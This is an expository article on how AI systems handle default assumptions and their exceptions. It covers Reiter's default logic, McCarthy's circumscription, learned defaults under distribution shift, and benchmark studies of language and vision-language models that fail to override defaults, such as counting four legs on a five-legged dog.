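# How AI systems act on default assumptions when circumstances become abnormal

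## Defaults, exceptions and why learned ones can fail silently

A default assumption, or default, is something a system takes to be true unless it has information to the contrary. People routinely assume, for example, that birds fly, that dogs have four legs, and that the traffic light at the next junction works. AI systems also act on defaults. Programmers write some of them as rules, and models learn others because they held throughout the training data. A good default is right nearly all the time, but this reliability is also a drawback, because a system can use the default for years before it meets a case where it is false.

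A defeater is information that should make a system give up a default in the case at hand. For example, "Tweety is a penguin" is a defeater for "Tweety flies". An override occurs when the defeater actually changes the system's conclusion or action, which does not always happen. In the 1970s and 1980s, logicians worked out how overrides should work for defaults that someone has written down, and their account shows what a trained model lacks.

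### Tweety the penguin

If a program's rules say that all birds fly, that penguins are birds and that penguins do not fly, adding a single penguin produces a contradiction. The first rule could instead list the exceptions, so that every bird flies unless it is a penguin, an ostrich and so on. *On Reasoning by Default*, a 1978 paper by Reiter from the University of British Columbia, showed that a program with this rule cannot conclude that Tweety flies if it knows only that Tweety is a bird, because it must first prove that Tweety is none of the listed exceptions.

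Reiter (1979), in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, proposed a logic with a new kind of rule. In his notation "birds fly" becomes

bird(x) : flies(x) / flies(x)

which reads: if x is a bird, and nothing the program accepts rules out that x flies, conclude that x flies. The part before the colon is the prerequisite, the part between the colon and the stroke is the justification, and the last part is the consequent.

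When the program has only the fact bird(Tweety), the rule's prerequisite holds. No fact implies that Tweety does not fly, so the justification also holds and the program adds flies(Tweety). The program then receives three more facts: Tweety is a penguin, every penguin is a bird, and no penguin flies. The prerequisite still holds because Tweety is still a bird. But the facts now imply ¬flies(Tweety), where ¬ means "not", so the justification fails and the rule does not apply. The program concludes that Tweety does not fly. The rule about birds is unchanged, and the program can still use it to conclude that a sparrow flies.

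Brewka, Niemelä and Truszczyński (2007), in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning*, identify the key question as what a default's justification must be consistent with. Reiter's answer is a set of beliefs called an extension. A candidate set is an extension if it contains exactly what follows from the facts plus the defaults whose justifications are consistent with that set. Before the news about penguins, a candidate containing only "Tweety is a bird" fails this test, because the default applies and adds the belief that she flies. "Tweety is a bird and flies" passes. After the news, any candidate in which Tweety flies contradicts the facts, and only the one in which she doesn't fly passes. The test is computationally demanding, and Brewka and colleagues note that for rules with the full expressive power of first-order logic, no algorithm can guarantee to confirm even the conclusions that do follow.

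Classical logic does not allow conclusions to be withdrawn in this way. It is monotonic, meaning that whatever follows from a set of premises still follows when more premises are added. Non-monotonic inference lacks this guarantee, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) treats that lack as the defining feature of logics for this sort of reasoning.

Withdrawing one assumption can also mean withdrawing other conclusions that depend on it. Reiter imagines a travel program that, without other information, assumes its client starts from Palo Alto and plans a whole trip on that assumption. If the client turns out to start from Los Angeles, the program must undo the first leg and possibly the last. It can find those parts only if it has stored the defaults behind each conclusion.

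John McCarthy at Stanford took another route to the same result. McCarthy (1985), in *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge*, writes the exception into the rule by means of a predicate *ab*, for "abnormal". In its simplest form the rule is

bird(x) ∧ ¬ab(x) → flies(x)

or: if x is a bird and x is not abnormal, then x flies. On its own this gets nowhere, since the program would have to prove that Tweety is not abnormal. McCarthy's method, circumscription, supplies the missing step by assuming that as few things are abnormal as the facts allow. If A(ab) stands for everything the program has about *ab*, circumscription strengthens it to

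A(ab) ∧ ¬∃p [A(p) ∧ p < ab]

The added part means that no predicate p which is true of strictly fewer things than *ab* would also fit the facts. When the only fact is that Tweety is a bird, the smallest fitting set of abnormal things is empty, so Tweety is normal and flies. Add that she is a penguin and that penguins do not fly. A normal bird would fly, Tweety does not, so Tweety must be abnormal, and the smallest fitting set now contains her alone. The old conclusion is gone and every other bird remains normal. (For this to work, the set of flying things has to be free to change during the minimisation.)

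McCarthy's full version splits abnormality into aspects, because every object is abnormal in some respect. A penguin, for example, is abnormal with respect to flying but normal with respect to feathers. His ostrich axiom marks ostriches as abnormal only in the aspect that the bird rule uses. This blocks the conclusion that ostriches can fly, but doesn't imply that they can't. A separate default adds that they can't, with its own exception clause in case some ostrich can. Information that defeats a default can therefore leave a system with no answer where it used to have one, rather than give it the opposite answer.

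### When two defaults disagree

In the walk-through above, "no penguin flies" was a hard fact. If it is only a default, both rules apply, and default logic alone does not determine whether Tweety flies. Brewka and colleagues show this with a professor who chairs her department. Professors normally teach and department chairs normally do not, so the theory has two extensions, one in which she teaches and one in which she does not.

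People settle such conflicts without much thought by preferring the more specific information. All penguins are birds but not all birds are penguins, so what is true of penguins overrides what is typically true of birds. This doesn't work when neither class contains the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the standard example of Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. Quakers are typically pacifists and Republicans typically are not, so a cautious reasoner draws no conclusion about whether Nixon was a pacifist.

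A program can also work out which rules should take priority because they are more specific. *Defeasible Conditionals using Answer Set Programming* (Dennison, Heyninck and Meyer, 2026) implements a procedure for this called rational closure. Suppose the input is "birds typically fly", "penguins typically do not fly" and the strict fact that penguins are birds. If the two rules had no exceptions, the three statements together would imply that no penguins exist. The procedure therefore treats penguins as exceptional and ranks the penguin rule above the bird rule. To answer a query about penguins, it discards ranks from the bottom until penguins become possible again, which removes the bird rule but keeps the penguin rule. However, it discards each rank as a whole. If the rules also include "birds typically have wings", that rule is discarded along with "birds typically fly" because they share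 a rank, and the procedure can no longer conclude that penguins have wings. Logicians call this the drowning problem, and McCarthy's separate aspects are one way to avoid it.

### Exceptions that nobody can list

All of this assumes that someone can state the exceptions. In 1982 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky argued that logic was the wrong tool for common sense, using birds as his example. McCarthy's reply, the memo *A Bird Can Fly* (1982), lists Minsky's exceptions to the rule that birds can fly as ostriches, dead birds and whatever else anyone might happen to think of. McCarthy had already described this difficulty in *Circumscription*, his 1980 paper on the method, and called it the qualification problem. A full statement of the conditions under which an action succeeds would need an impractical number of qualifications. Crossing a river in a rowboat, for example, requires unbroken oars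 and rowlocks that fit each other, and someone will always think of a further requirement. McCarthy imagines a dunce who is given a river-crossing puzzle and proposes a bridge, then a helicopter, and who rejects the official solution because the boat might leak or a sea monster might swallow it.

One solution is to write a single rule that a boat can cross the river unless something prevents it, without listing every possible obstacle. Circumscription adds the conjecture that nothing prevents the crossing except what the known facts imply. The rule then doesn't need to change when a new kind of problem arises. If someone reports a leak, it no longer follows that the boat can cross.

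Default reasoning can account for an exception, such as the leak, only if someone reports it. McCarthy says the conclusion is correct only if the reasoner took all the relevant facts into account. He adds that circumscription works as a rule of inference in puzzles and as a rule of conjecture in life. Reiter makes a similar point about airline timetables. A traveller who finds no direct flight from Vancouver to New York concludes that none exists, which is sound only if the timetable is complete. A program with flawless default logic but no record that Tweety is a penguin will conclude that she flies, and nothing about the answer will look odd.

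One advantage of written defaults is that they need not describe what is common. McCarthy gives the example of a customer who orders a birdcage. If the builder leaves off the top, the customer need not pay, even though he never mentioned that his bird could fly. If the bird was a penguin, it was up to the customer to say so. This convention would hold even if most caged birds were flightless, whereas a learned default is supported only by how often it held in the data.

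### A default that nobody wrote

A learned default is one that no one wrote down and that a model acquired because it held in its training data. A model with three adjustable numbers is enough to show how this happens. Let a logistic model estimate the probability p that an animal flies:

p = σ(b + w₁·bird + w₂·penguin), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The inputs "bird" and "penguin" are 1 or 0. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and training adjusts b, w₁ and w₂. Suppose the training data contain 1,000 birds, of which 980 fly and 20 have injured wings, and 1,000 mammals, of which 20 are bats. There are no penguins, so the penguin column holds 2,000 zeros.

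Training goes through the examples and moves each weight against its gradient, the rate at which the error measure changes with that weight. For logistic models with the usual error measure (cross-entropy), one example contributes to each weight's gradient

(p − y) × input

where y is the correct label, 1 for an animal that flies and 0 for one that does not. For w₂ the input is always 0, so the gradient is (p − y) × 0 = 0, however wrong the prediction was. The weight w₂ never moves. Meanwhile b and w₁ settle where the predictions match the frequencies in the data, at b ≈ −3.89 and w₁ ≈ 7.78, which gives a mammal a 2% chance of flying and a bird 98%.

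For a penguin, bird = 1 and penguin = 1, so the sum inside σ is −3.89 + 7.78 + w₂, or 3.89 + w₂, where w₂ still has the value it had before training. If that value was zero, the model gives the penguin a 98% chance of flying. If it was a small random number between −0.05 and 0.05, the chance is between 97.9% and 98.1%. The chance would fall below one half only if w₂ were below −3.89, and nothing in the data moves it there. Many training recipes add a penalty on large weights, but that would only move w₂ towards zero.

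The model gives the same output for a penguin as for a sparrow. The 98% is how often birds in the training data flew, and it would be the same if the model had seen ten thousand penguins and learned from them that this input makes no difference. Other inputs can make the error worse. If the data also has a column for "swims", and the ducks in it fly slightly more reliably than the other birds, training may give swimming a positive weight, so that the model rates a swimming penguin as more likely to fly than a sparrow.

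In default logic, one added sentence is enough to override a default. The logistic model needs repeated updates. A penguin labelled "does not fly" finally produces a gradient on w₂, of about 0.98, but with a step size of 0.1 and the other two parameters held fixed, it takes about fifty such updates to bring the model's estimated probability that a penguin flies below one half.

Real models are more complex than this example. Large language models are trained on a lot of text about penguins, and exceptions seldom have an input of their own. Still, in any neural network, as in the example, the gradient on a first-layer weight contains the input as a factor, so a weight on an input that is always zero gets no correction from the data. A more general version of the problem doesn't require inputs that are always zero. If a default held in every training example, a model with only the default and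 a model that also has the right exceptions fit the data equally well, so the data don't determine which one training produces.

### Shift and silence

The penguin became a problem when the model was given animals unlike those in its training data. Any difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use is a distribution shift, and the two main kinds behave quite differently.

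In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but the relation between input and correct answer, P(y | x), stays the same. At a penguin colony, most of the logistic model's inputs would be of a kind absent from its training data, but the correct answer for a penguin would be the same as before. Covariate shift is not always harmful. If the only change is that the inputs include more sparrows and fewer mammals than the training data did, the model's answers stay as good as they were.

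In concept shift, P(y | x) changes, so the correct answer for the same input is different. Suppose a zoo clips the wings of the birds in its aviary. Each record still shows bird = 1, penguin = 0, as in training, so the model still predicts a 98% chance that the bird can fly, which is now badly wrong.

Whether a change is a covariate shift or a concept shift depends partly on which inputs the system records. If the model has a penguin column, moving it to the colony is a covariate shift. Without that column, the same move is a concept shift, because the input is just bird = 1, for which the right answer was nearly always "flies" and is now "does not fly". The difference matters in practice because engineers can look for covariate shift in the inputs without knowing any correct answers. A pure concept shift leaves the inputs unchanged, so they can find it only by comparing predictions with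 what happened.

The 98% prediction for the penguin is a silent failure, meaning a wrong output with no warning and no drop in stated confidence. Logic programs can also fail silently, as the incomplete timetable does. But a program in Reiter's logic explicitly checks for contrary information every time it applies a default, and it can list the defaults behind each answer so that a person who doubts the answer can review them. The logistic model multiplies and adds, with no step that checks for contrary information.

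### Where the defeater was

Silent failures look much alike from outside, but a remedy that works for one can be useless for another. Which remedy works depends largely on where the defeater, the fact that should have overridden the default, was when the system failed.

The information that makes a case an exception may be in the input, in a form the system can handle, and still go unused. For example, a language model may be able to describe penguins correctly, be told that Tweety is a penguin, and still answer that she flies. More sensors or more data about the case would not help, because the fault lies in how the model turns its input into an answer. Researchers test language models on rules and exceptions like these.

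The input may also be visibly unfamiliar. Perhaps no single item in it shows what is wrong, but as a whole it does not look like the training data. Deciding whether a single input is unlike the training data is called out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, and it can catch cases for which nobody foresaw the exception. It would easily catch the logistic model's penguin, which has a 1 in a column that held 2,000 zeros. (That penguin is also a case of an unused defeater, so the categories overlap.) However, the model can still be right about an unfamiliar input. If the data also had a column for "has a ring on its leg" that was zero throughout training, a ringed sparrow would look exactly as novel as the penguin, but the model would correctly predict that it flies.

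The hardest cases are those where the system does not observe the fact that makes the default wrong. The record of a bird with clipped wings is identical to thousands of training records, so no analysis of that record can reveal the clipping. The system needs help from another sensor, a person who knows about the clipping, or a monitor, which is a separate procedure that tracks a deployed model and raises an alarm when its performance may have fallen.

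Any such case can be analyzed by asking what the default was, what defeated it, whether the system had that information, and what the system did.

The third question needs care because "the system" is often larger than the model. A hospital's staff may know of an epidemic that appears in none of the model's inputs, in which case the defeater was available to the hospital but not to the model. The fourth question has more possible answers than right and wrong. A system may carry on with its default, override it and reach a better conclusion, or resort to a fallback. A fallback is what a system does once it judges that its normal behaviour no longer applies, such as stopping or asking a person. For a classifier or a chatbot, the usual fallback is abstention, which means declining to answer or act because the system judges itself not reliable enough. A fallback rests on assumptions of its own,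 for instance that a person is free to answer, or that the place where a machine stops is safe.

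## Language models given a rule and an exception

The simplest way to test whether a language model can override a default is to put the default and an exception to it in the same prompt. A wrong answer then can't result from missing information, but it can result from an unclear question or unclear grading, as may have happened in some of the studies below.

Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026), in *DERELAB*, credit Rudinger and colleagues with the first natural-language dataset for tests of this kind, in 2020. Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, cite two 2024 studies, one by Leidinger and colleagues and one by Allaway and colleagues, which found that models reason with sentences such as "birds fly" in a partly non-monotonic way. Allaway and McKeown (2025) tested 12 models on five default rules. Kirkpatrick and Sterken tested 28 models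 on 20 patterns of reasoning.

### "Birds fly" and "all birds fly"

A typical question in this test is whether we can defeasibly infer that David has a tail from the premises "Dogs have a tail" and "David is a dog". A defeasible inference is one that further information could overturn. The model may answer only "yes" or "no". Each argument pattern comes in 20 versions with ordinary words and 20 with invented ones, such as "zarpies live in the ocean". The models' rates of answering "yes" on the two sets had an average correlation of 0.95, which suggests that their answers depended mainly on the form of the argument and not on what they had learned about dogs.

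The models date from 2023 and 2024, and none is a reasoning model of the kind companies released later. Even so, the best did very well on the 15 patterns that experts consider uncontroversial. Claude 3 Opus scored 96.5% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 96.0% with no worked examples in the prompt, and seven of the 28 models scored above 90%.

A model that always answered "yes" would score about 80% on this test, because "yes" is the correct answer for 12 of the 15 patterns. That is a better baseline than the 50% Kirkpatrick and Sterken give for random guessing. Microsoft's small model Phi-2 scored 80.1%, and the two larger Llama 2 chat models scored 79.9% and 78.1%. Their results may reflect little more than a tendency to answer "yes".

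The patterns where the right answer is "no" are therefore more informative. One directly tests an override by asking whether we can infer that Tweety flies, given that birds fly, Tweety is a bird, and Tweety does not fly. The 28 models correctly answered "no" 87% of the time on average, but this is about the easiest possible override, because the premises directly deny the conclusion.

The models did much worse when the prompt mentioned an exception that should have made no difference. Suppose heavy blocks are normally located on the table, blocks A and B are both heavy, and A is not on the table. The default still applies to B, because nothing marks B as unusual. The average score on problems like this was 59%, compared with 80.5% on problems with a default and no exception. In many cases, the models apparently dropped the rule altogether because of one exception.

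Kirkpatrick and Sterken suspected that models read "birds fly" as "all birds fly". The first sentence is what linguists call a generic, a generalization with no word such as "all" or "most", and it tolerates exceptions, while the second does not. To test this, they changed the question and asked whether the conclusion follows deductively, meaning that it must be true if the premises are. "All dogs have a tail" deductively implies that David the dog has a tail, but "dogs have a tail" does not, because David might be an exception. The models answered "yes" about 75% of the time in both cases on this simplest pattern.

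We would expect this result if the models treat generics as universal statements, but also if they lean towards "yes" whatever the question. For seven of the eight patterns in this comparison, the models that did best on the defeasible questions tended to do worst on the deductive ones, which a general lean towards "yes" would also produce. Kirkpatrick and Sterken mention both explanations, and their data do not show which is right.

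The wording also mattered a lot. "Defeasibly" is a technical term that few people use outside philosophy and law. When the pattern with the irrelevant exception was rewritten as an ordinary "if" sentence that asked whether the conclusion was reasonable, the models' results had almost no correlation with those for the original wording (−0.05). The answer key also follows expert opinion, which doesn't always match how people reason. In experiments that Kirkpatrick and Sterken cite, people often resisted a default conclusion about an individual already known to break another default.

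When prompts told the 18 models that had scored above 75% to write out their reasoning before answering, their accuracy fell by an average of 11 points. This was the most surprising result, since the technique, called chain-of-thought prompting, usually helps on logic problems.

However, the fall was uneven. Three older chat models, Yi 34B and the two larger Llama 2 models, lost between 33 and 42 points each and account for more than half of the total loss. The other 15 lost 5.6 points on average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost almost nothing, and both versions of GPT-4o improved, one of them by 17 points. The two Llama 2 models are also among those whose original scores an "always yes" habit would explain, so they may have done little default reasoning in the first place.

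Kirkpatrick and Sterken examined wrong answers from three models. One prompt given to Gemini 1.5 Flash stated that hummingbirds drink nectar, that Frank is a hummingbird that doesn't, and that Henry is also a hummingbird. The model wrote that Henry probably drinks nectar but that this could turn out to be false, and answered "no". But any defeasible conclusion could turn out to be false, so that possibility was no reason to reject this one. In other answers, the models treated a single exception as a counterexample to the rule, or required statistics on how many members of the group fit it.

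### When the exception arrives later

Kirkpatrick and Sterken's questions give the model all the premises at once. In practice, a defeater often arrives after a system has reached a conclusion. Sadhu and colleagues tested this with a program that generates conversations in which facts arrive one at a time. They ran 900 conversations on nine models. They tested one of these, Qwen3-32B, both with and without its thinking mode, in which it reasons at length before answering. The objects have invented names, so a model can't rely on knowledge of real ones.

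In a very simple conversation, the model might be told that the Zibber is a tool and that tools generally contain titanium, then asked whether the Zibber contains titanium. The right answer is "yes". The next message states that the Zibber is an exception to this rule, and the model must answer the same question again with "yes", "no" or "unknown". It is then asked whether the new fact strengthened the case for the conclusion, weakened it or had no effect. The real conversations have longer chains of rules, as well as irrelevant facts and experts who contradict each other.

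Sadhu and colleagues measure what they call the bias gap:

bias gap = accuracy on updates that support the model's current conclusion − accuracy on updates that defeat it

They interpret a positive gap as confirmation bias, the human tendency to accept evidence that fits one's beliefs and resist evidence that doesn't. GPT-5.1 was right 97% of the time when a new fact supported the "yes" it had just given, but 3.5% of the time (about 45 of 1,282 cases) when a new fact defeated that answer, a gap of 0.935.

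The table gives results for six of the ten configurations on the conversations about default rules. "Kept first answer" is how often a model ended on the answer it began with, out of the cases where the correct answer had changed during the conversation.

| Model | Right when the update supports | Right when the update defeats | Labels a defeating update "weakening" | Kept first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
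| GPT-5.1 | 97.0% | 3.5% | 64.3% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 87.1% | 20.3% | 95.4% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 69.7% | 14.9% | 85.1% | 18.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.6% | 30.7% | 80.3% | 48.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 88.1% | 87.3% | 70.8% | 3.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 99.4% | 90.7% | 97.0% | 4.7% |

Whether GPT-5.1's wrong answers show that it almost never changes its mind depends on what those answers were. The answer key requires "no" once an update has defeated the conclusion. But if we learn only that the Zibber is an exception to the rule about tools and titanium, we don't know what it contains. Like McCarthy's axiom about ostriches, the update blocks the old conclusion without supporting the opposite one, so "unknown" is a reasonable answer and arguably better than "no". Other defeating updates deny a property outright. If that property is the one in question, "no" is clearly right, but if it is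 only an earlier link in the chain of rules, "unknown" is again defensible.

Sadhu and colleagues don't report how many of the wrong answers were "yes" and how many were "unknown", but two of their other results suggest that "unknown" was common. GPT-5-mini answered only a fifth of the defeating updates correctly, yet it almost never ended a conversation on its first answer when the correct answer had changed. When it moved away from "yes" and was still marked wrong, it had presumably moved to "unknown".

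The other hint comes from a separate set of conversations, in which objects inherit properties through a hierarchy of categories. The instructions there tell the model to answer "no" if something explicitly blocks the inheritance, while the instructions for default rules never explain what "no" means. GPT-5.1's bias gap was 0.25 in the hierarchy conversations, compared with 0.94 for default rules, and GPT-5-mini's gap vanished. But the hierarchy conversations are also simpler in other ways, so the explanation of "no" may not be what reduced the gap, and for five of the ten configurations the gap was larger there.

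The marking probably explains much of GPT-5-mini's gap, since a model that answers "unknown" has given up the default. It can't explain all of GPT-5.1's gap, because that model ended on its original answer in 43% of cases where the truth had changed. Several other models, including Gemma-4-31B, gave the expected "no" about 90% of the time under the same instructions.

The same uncertainty affects another of the study's findings. GPT-5-mini labelled 95% of the defeating updates "weakening", yet answered the main question correctly on only 20% of them. For Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 85% and 15%. Sadhu and colleagues' interpretation is that the models identify the loss of support for the conclusion but don't apply it in their answers. But if the models usually answered "unknown" to the main question, their responses were consistent, because weakened support is a good reason to move from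 "yes" to "unknown".

They also asked six models for the label first, to check whether the order of the questions mattered. The share of correct labels fell from 97% to 26% for Gemma-4-31B and from 80% to 41% for Qwen3-32B, so much of the apparent knowledge seems to have depended on answering the main question first. The six models did not include GPT-5-mini or Llama-3.1-70B, where the split was widest. The bias gap stayed about the same for Gemma-4-31B and grew for the other five.

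Some models instead gave up conclusions too easily. In the easier hierarchy conversations, Llama-3.1-8B switched to a wrong answer after 36% of irrelevant updates, while GPT-5.1 did so after fewer than 1%. A model that rarely changes its answer will score well on irrelevant updates and poorly on defeating ones, so neither score is very informative alone.

### Why reasoning hurt in one study and helped in the other

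Thinking mode raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy on defeating updates from 31% to 87% and cut the bias gap from 0.67 to 0.01. This looks like the reverse of what Kirkpatrick and Sterken found. No model was run on both tests with and without reasoning, so any explanation is partly guesswork, but the studies differ in ways that probably matter.

One difference is that Kirkpatrick and Sterken's questions mostly take a single step, while DERELAB requires a model to track which rules still apply after many updates. Working through the updates step by step is a good way to do that. In Kirkpatrick and Sterken's questions, the hard part is understanding what kind of inference is needed. Writing more text doesn't help with that, and it gives a model more chances to wrongly apply the standards of deductive logic, as Gemini did with the hummingbirds.

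The models differ as well. Chain-of-thought prompting means asking an ordinary chat model to explain its reasoning, whereas developers train a thinking mode specifically to reach better answers. Even in the older study, the damage was mostly in weaker models.

A third possibility is that reasoning makes models more cautious about defaults. Extra caution would lower scores in the first study, where the right answer was usually to let the default stand, and raise them on DERELAB's defeating updates, where the right answer is to drop the default. Qwen3-32B's results on supporting updates fit this explanation, since thinking lowered its accuracy there from 98% to 88%. GPT-4o's improvement in the first study doesn't fit, so caution can't explain all the results.

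### How wide an exception should be

In both of these studies, the experimenters wrote the exception. A harder task is to notice that a default has failed and work out which other cases it fails for. Cooper, Sadhu and Velasquez (2026), in *DeFAb*, illustrate this with a theory that predicts that all birds fly, and an observed penguin that doesn't. Exempting only that penguin leaves the theory wrong about the next one. Exempting all birds throws away good predictions about the others. The useful exception covers penguins. (One observation can't establish that penguins are the right group, so the example simply stipulates it.)

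Their benchmark uses theories built from the Gene Ontology, a curated database of what genes and their products do. In most of the 336 test tasks, a model must supply a missing fact or rule, and in 36 it must write an exception to a prediction that an observation contradicts. A program then recomputes everything the theory predicts and accepts the exception if the contradicted prediction is gone and all the others remain. Withdrawing a conclusion counts as full success, unlike in DERELAB, because the theory does not also have to predict the opposite.

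Simple symbolic procedures solve all 336 tasks without a language model, and so do two of the six models Cooper and colleagues tested. The other four models produced 1,054 failures across two prompt styles: 652 broke the answer-format rules, 366 hit the length limit, and only 36 were in an acceptable form but failed to fix the theory.

The tasks are easy partly because the test accepts an exception that names a single individual, which is like exempting one penguin, rather than all penguins, from the rule that birds fly. A solver can pass without finding any pattern that applies to other cases, so a perfect score is weak evidence that it can choose a sensible exception.

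The test is better at catching exceptions that are too broad. Cooper and colleagues submitted a deliberately over-broad exception for each of the 36 revision tasks. All of these exceptions removed the contradicted prediction, but 34 also destroyed other predictions, and the program rejected all 34. None of the acceptable exceptions that the models wrote destroyed other predictions.

To catch exceptions that are too narrow, Cooper and colleagues are developing tasks with additional cases. Let W be the set of predictions that ought to go, which includes the contradicted one and any others that share its problem, such as the prediction that a second penguin flies. If E is the set of everything the theory predicts before the change and E′ the set afterwards, the new test requires

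E \ E′ = W

where E \ E′ means the predictions in E that are no longer in E′. Exempting one penguin removes too little, and exempting all birds removes too much. The new tasks were still under development in October 2026, so there were no model results for them.

Batzoglou, in *ABD*, a benchmark presented at the 2026 KR conference on knowledge representation, does test exceptions on cases that the model hasn't seen. It uses McCarthy's device of a predicate for "abnormal", and the model has to write the definition. One of its defaults is

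∃y (R(x, y) ∧ P(y)) ∧ ¬ab(x) → Q(x)

or: if x has the relation R to something with property P, and x is not abnormal, then x has property Q. Each task describes several small worlds of 9 to 12 objects, some of which break the default. Suppose object a breaks it in one world and object c in another, and both also have the relation S to something. The model could then define an object as abnormal if it has the relation S to anything, and this one rule would repair both worlds.

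A model could always make the theory consistent by calling every object abnormal. A solver therefore also counts the objects the definition marks as abnormal and compares the total with the smallest number that would work. In effect, the model has to carry out McCarthy's minimization with a single formula that covers every world. The solver computes its minimum without that requirement, so some of the surplus exceptions may be unavoidable.

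Batzoglou ran 11 models on 600 tasks between January and March 2026, then checked each definition on five new worlds per task. The table shows five of the models. Surplus exceptions are averages per world, taken only over definitions that worked. Formula size is roughly the number of symbols and operators in the definition.

| Model | Works on given worlds | Works on new worlds | Surplus exceptions, given worlds | Surplus exceptions, new worlds | Formula size |
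|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.8% | 62.2% | 1.05 | 2.24 | 14.7 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 95.9% | 80.6% | 1.55 | 2.64 | 10.8 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 95.2% | 82.2% | 1.51 | 2.54 | 11.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 85.2% | 24.8% | 0.42 | 1.37 | 65.9 |
| GPT-4o | 19.8% | 19.0% | 3.04 | 4.01 | 6.9 |

GPT-4o, released in 2024, rarely wrote a definition that worked at all, while the best models of early 2026 nearly always did. Their definitions were still often too broad or too narrow. GPT-5.4 came closest to the minimum number of exceptions on the given worlds, but its formulas were very long, and only a quarter of its definitions worked on new worlds. Batzoglou suggests that such formulas split the given worlds into special cases instead of capturing a general rule. Across models, among definitions that worked on the given worlds, 85% of those no longer than the benchmark's reference formula also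 worked on new worlds, compared with 28% of longer ones.

Missing information made it even harder to write an exception that also worked on new worlds. In the strictest version of the task, some facts about each world are unknown, and the definition must work however they turn out. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a definition that did so on the given worlds in 99% of tasks, but on the new worlds in only 49%. When all the facts were visible, the figures were 100% and 87%. The new worlds came from the same generator as the given ones, and Batzoglou had not selected them to defeat shortcuts, so these failures occurred without an unusual or hostile test.

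## Image models that count four legs on a five-legged dog

A vision-language model answers questions about pictures. An image encoder turns the picture into numbers, which a language model processes together with the words of the question. Such a model has learned the default that dogs have four legs. Unlike in the tests of language models above, the prompt states neither the rule nor an exception. If the dog in the picture has five legs, the defeater is visible and the model only has to count the legs.

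### One leg too many

In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini on images of animals with an extra leg. To make the images, they asked o4-mini for a list of 100 well-known animals, had an image generator draw each one from the side, and then told the generator to add a leg. They checked the images by hand and kept 91 animals whose extra leg was clearly visible: 23 birds with three legs and 68 mammals with five.

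They also gave Adidas shoes a fourth stripe, added or removed a star or stripe on flags, removed or changed one chess piece, and added or removed a row or column on game boards. One task needs no outside knowledge. The model sees a grid in which the number of marks per cell follows a regular pattern, except in one cell, and has to count the marks in that cell.

The questions were neutral, for example "How many legs does this animal have?" All five models answered every question correctly on a check set of 66 unaltered pictures. The table shows their average results on the altered pictures. The "usual answer" is the number that would be right for the unaltered item or, in the grids, the number that the surrounding pattern predicts. The last column shows the share of wrong answers that were the usual answer.

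| Altered item | Correct | Usual answer | Usual answer, share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals with an extra leg | 2% | 94% | 96% |
| Car and shoe logos | 6% | 93% | 99% |
| Flags | 9% | 89% | 98% |
| Chess and xiangqi pieces | 26% | 68% | 92% |
| Rows and columns of game boards | 2% | 93% | 96% |
| Odd cell in a patterned grid | 22% | 43% | 56% |

The 2% average for animals comes almost entirely from GPT-4.1, which got 10% right. The other four models each scored below 1%. A seventh task used optical illusions, redrawn so that the well-known answer became wrong. The models averaged 78% on the original drawings and 24% on the redrawn ones, although Claude Sonnet 3.7 did better on the redrawn ones.

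The models' stated confidence doesn't reveal these errors. When Vo and colleagues asked two of the models how confident they were, o4-mini averaged 85% and Claude Sonnet 3.7 averaged 98%, but their accuracy was about 20% and 16%. Repeating the question doesn't reveal the errors either, because the models gave the same answer more than 90% of the time over five runs.

### What weakens the default

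*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) uses a larger test of 554 pairs of pictures. The pictures in each pair differ only in the number of one part, such as a giraffe with one head and the same giraffe with five. Most of the numbers are small because models miscount large groups of anything. The 16 models tested, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, chose from four possible answers, with reasoning switched off for the main test.

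The models' average accuracy was 91.6% on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. Each human answer is a majority vote of about 25 people, so a single person would probably do slightly worse. In the earlier study, individuals who saw an altered animal for two seconds counted its legs correctly 94% of the time.

About 77% of the models' wrong answers on altered pictures were the usual number, such as four legs for a dog. If the models had picked at random among the three wrong options, they would have chosen the usual number a third of the time. The multiple-choice format didn't cause this, because the results were similar when the models had to supply the number themselves.

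The models did much worse with missing parts than with added ones. They gave the usual number for 64–67% of pictures with a part removed and 22–36% of those with a part added. This may be because a model can see an extra tail in the picture but has to check whether a leg is missing.

The default seems to start when a model recognizes the subject. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question changed almost nothing, so the name doesn't trigger it. Alzahrani and colleagues then kept the counted parts sharp and blurred everything else, which makes the animal harder to recognize but leaves its legs countable. Accuracy on altered pictures rose by 4.3 points, and answers giving the usual number fell by 4.8. When Vo and colleagues removed the backgrounds from their pictures, accuracy rose far more, from 17% to 38%. But they also cropped some pictures to the relevant part and redrew others, which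 may have made counting easier.

Accuracy was 53.8% when the models were told that some pictures were altered, that counts might be unrealistic, and that they should count only what they saw. These instructions had the same average effect as blurring. Even with such a strong hint that their default might be false in these pictures, the models got nearly half of them wrong.

Reasoning before answering helped about as little. It added 3.8 points on average in the four models that Alzahrani and colleagues tested with it, each in a single run. Vo and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the length of the reasoning up to about 40% and then fell, while usual answers kept falling. In other words, long reasoning often got a model away from "four" without getting it to "five". (Models may also reason longest about the pictures they find hardest, so the length itself may not have caused the decline.)

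Giving the model a normal picture for comparison isn't enough either. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), GPT-5 answered 26.7% of the counting questions correctly when it received the ordinary and altered pictures together, 11.6 points more than with the altered picture alone.

### Newer models

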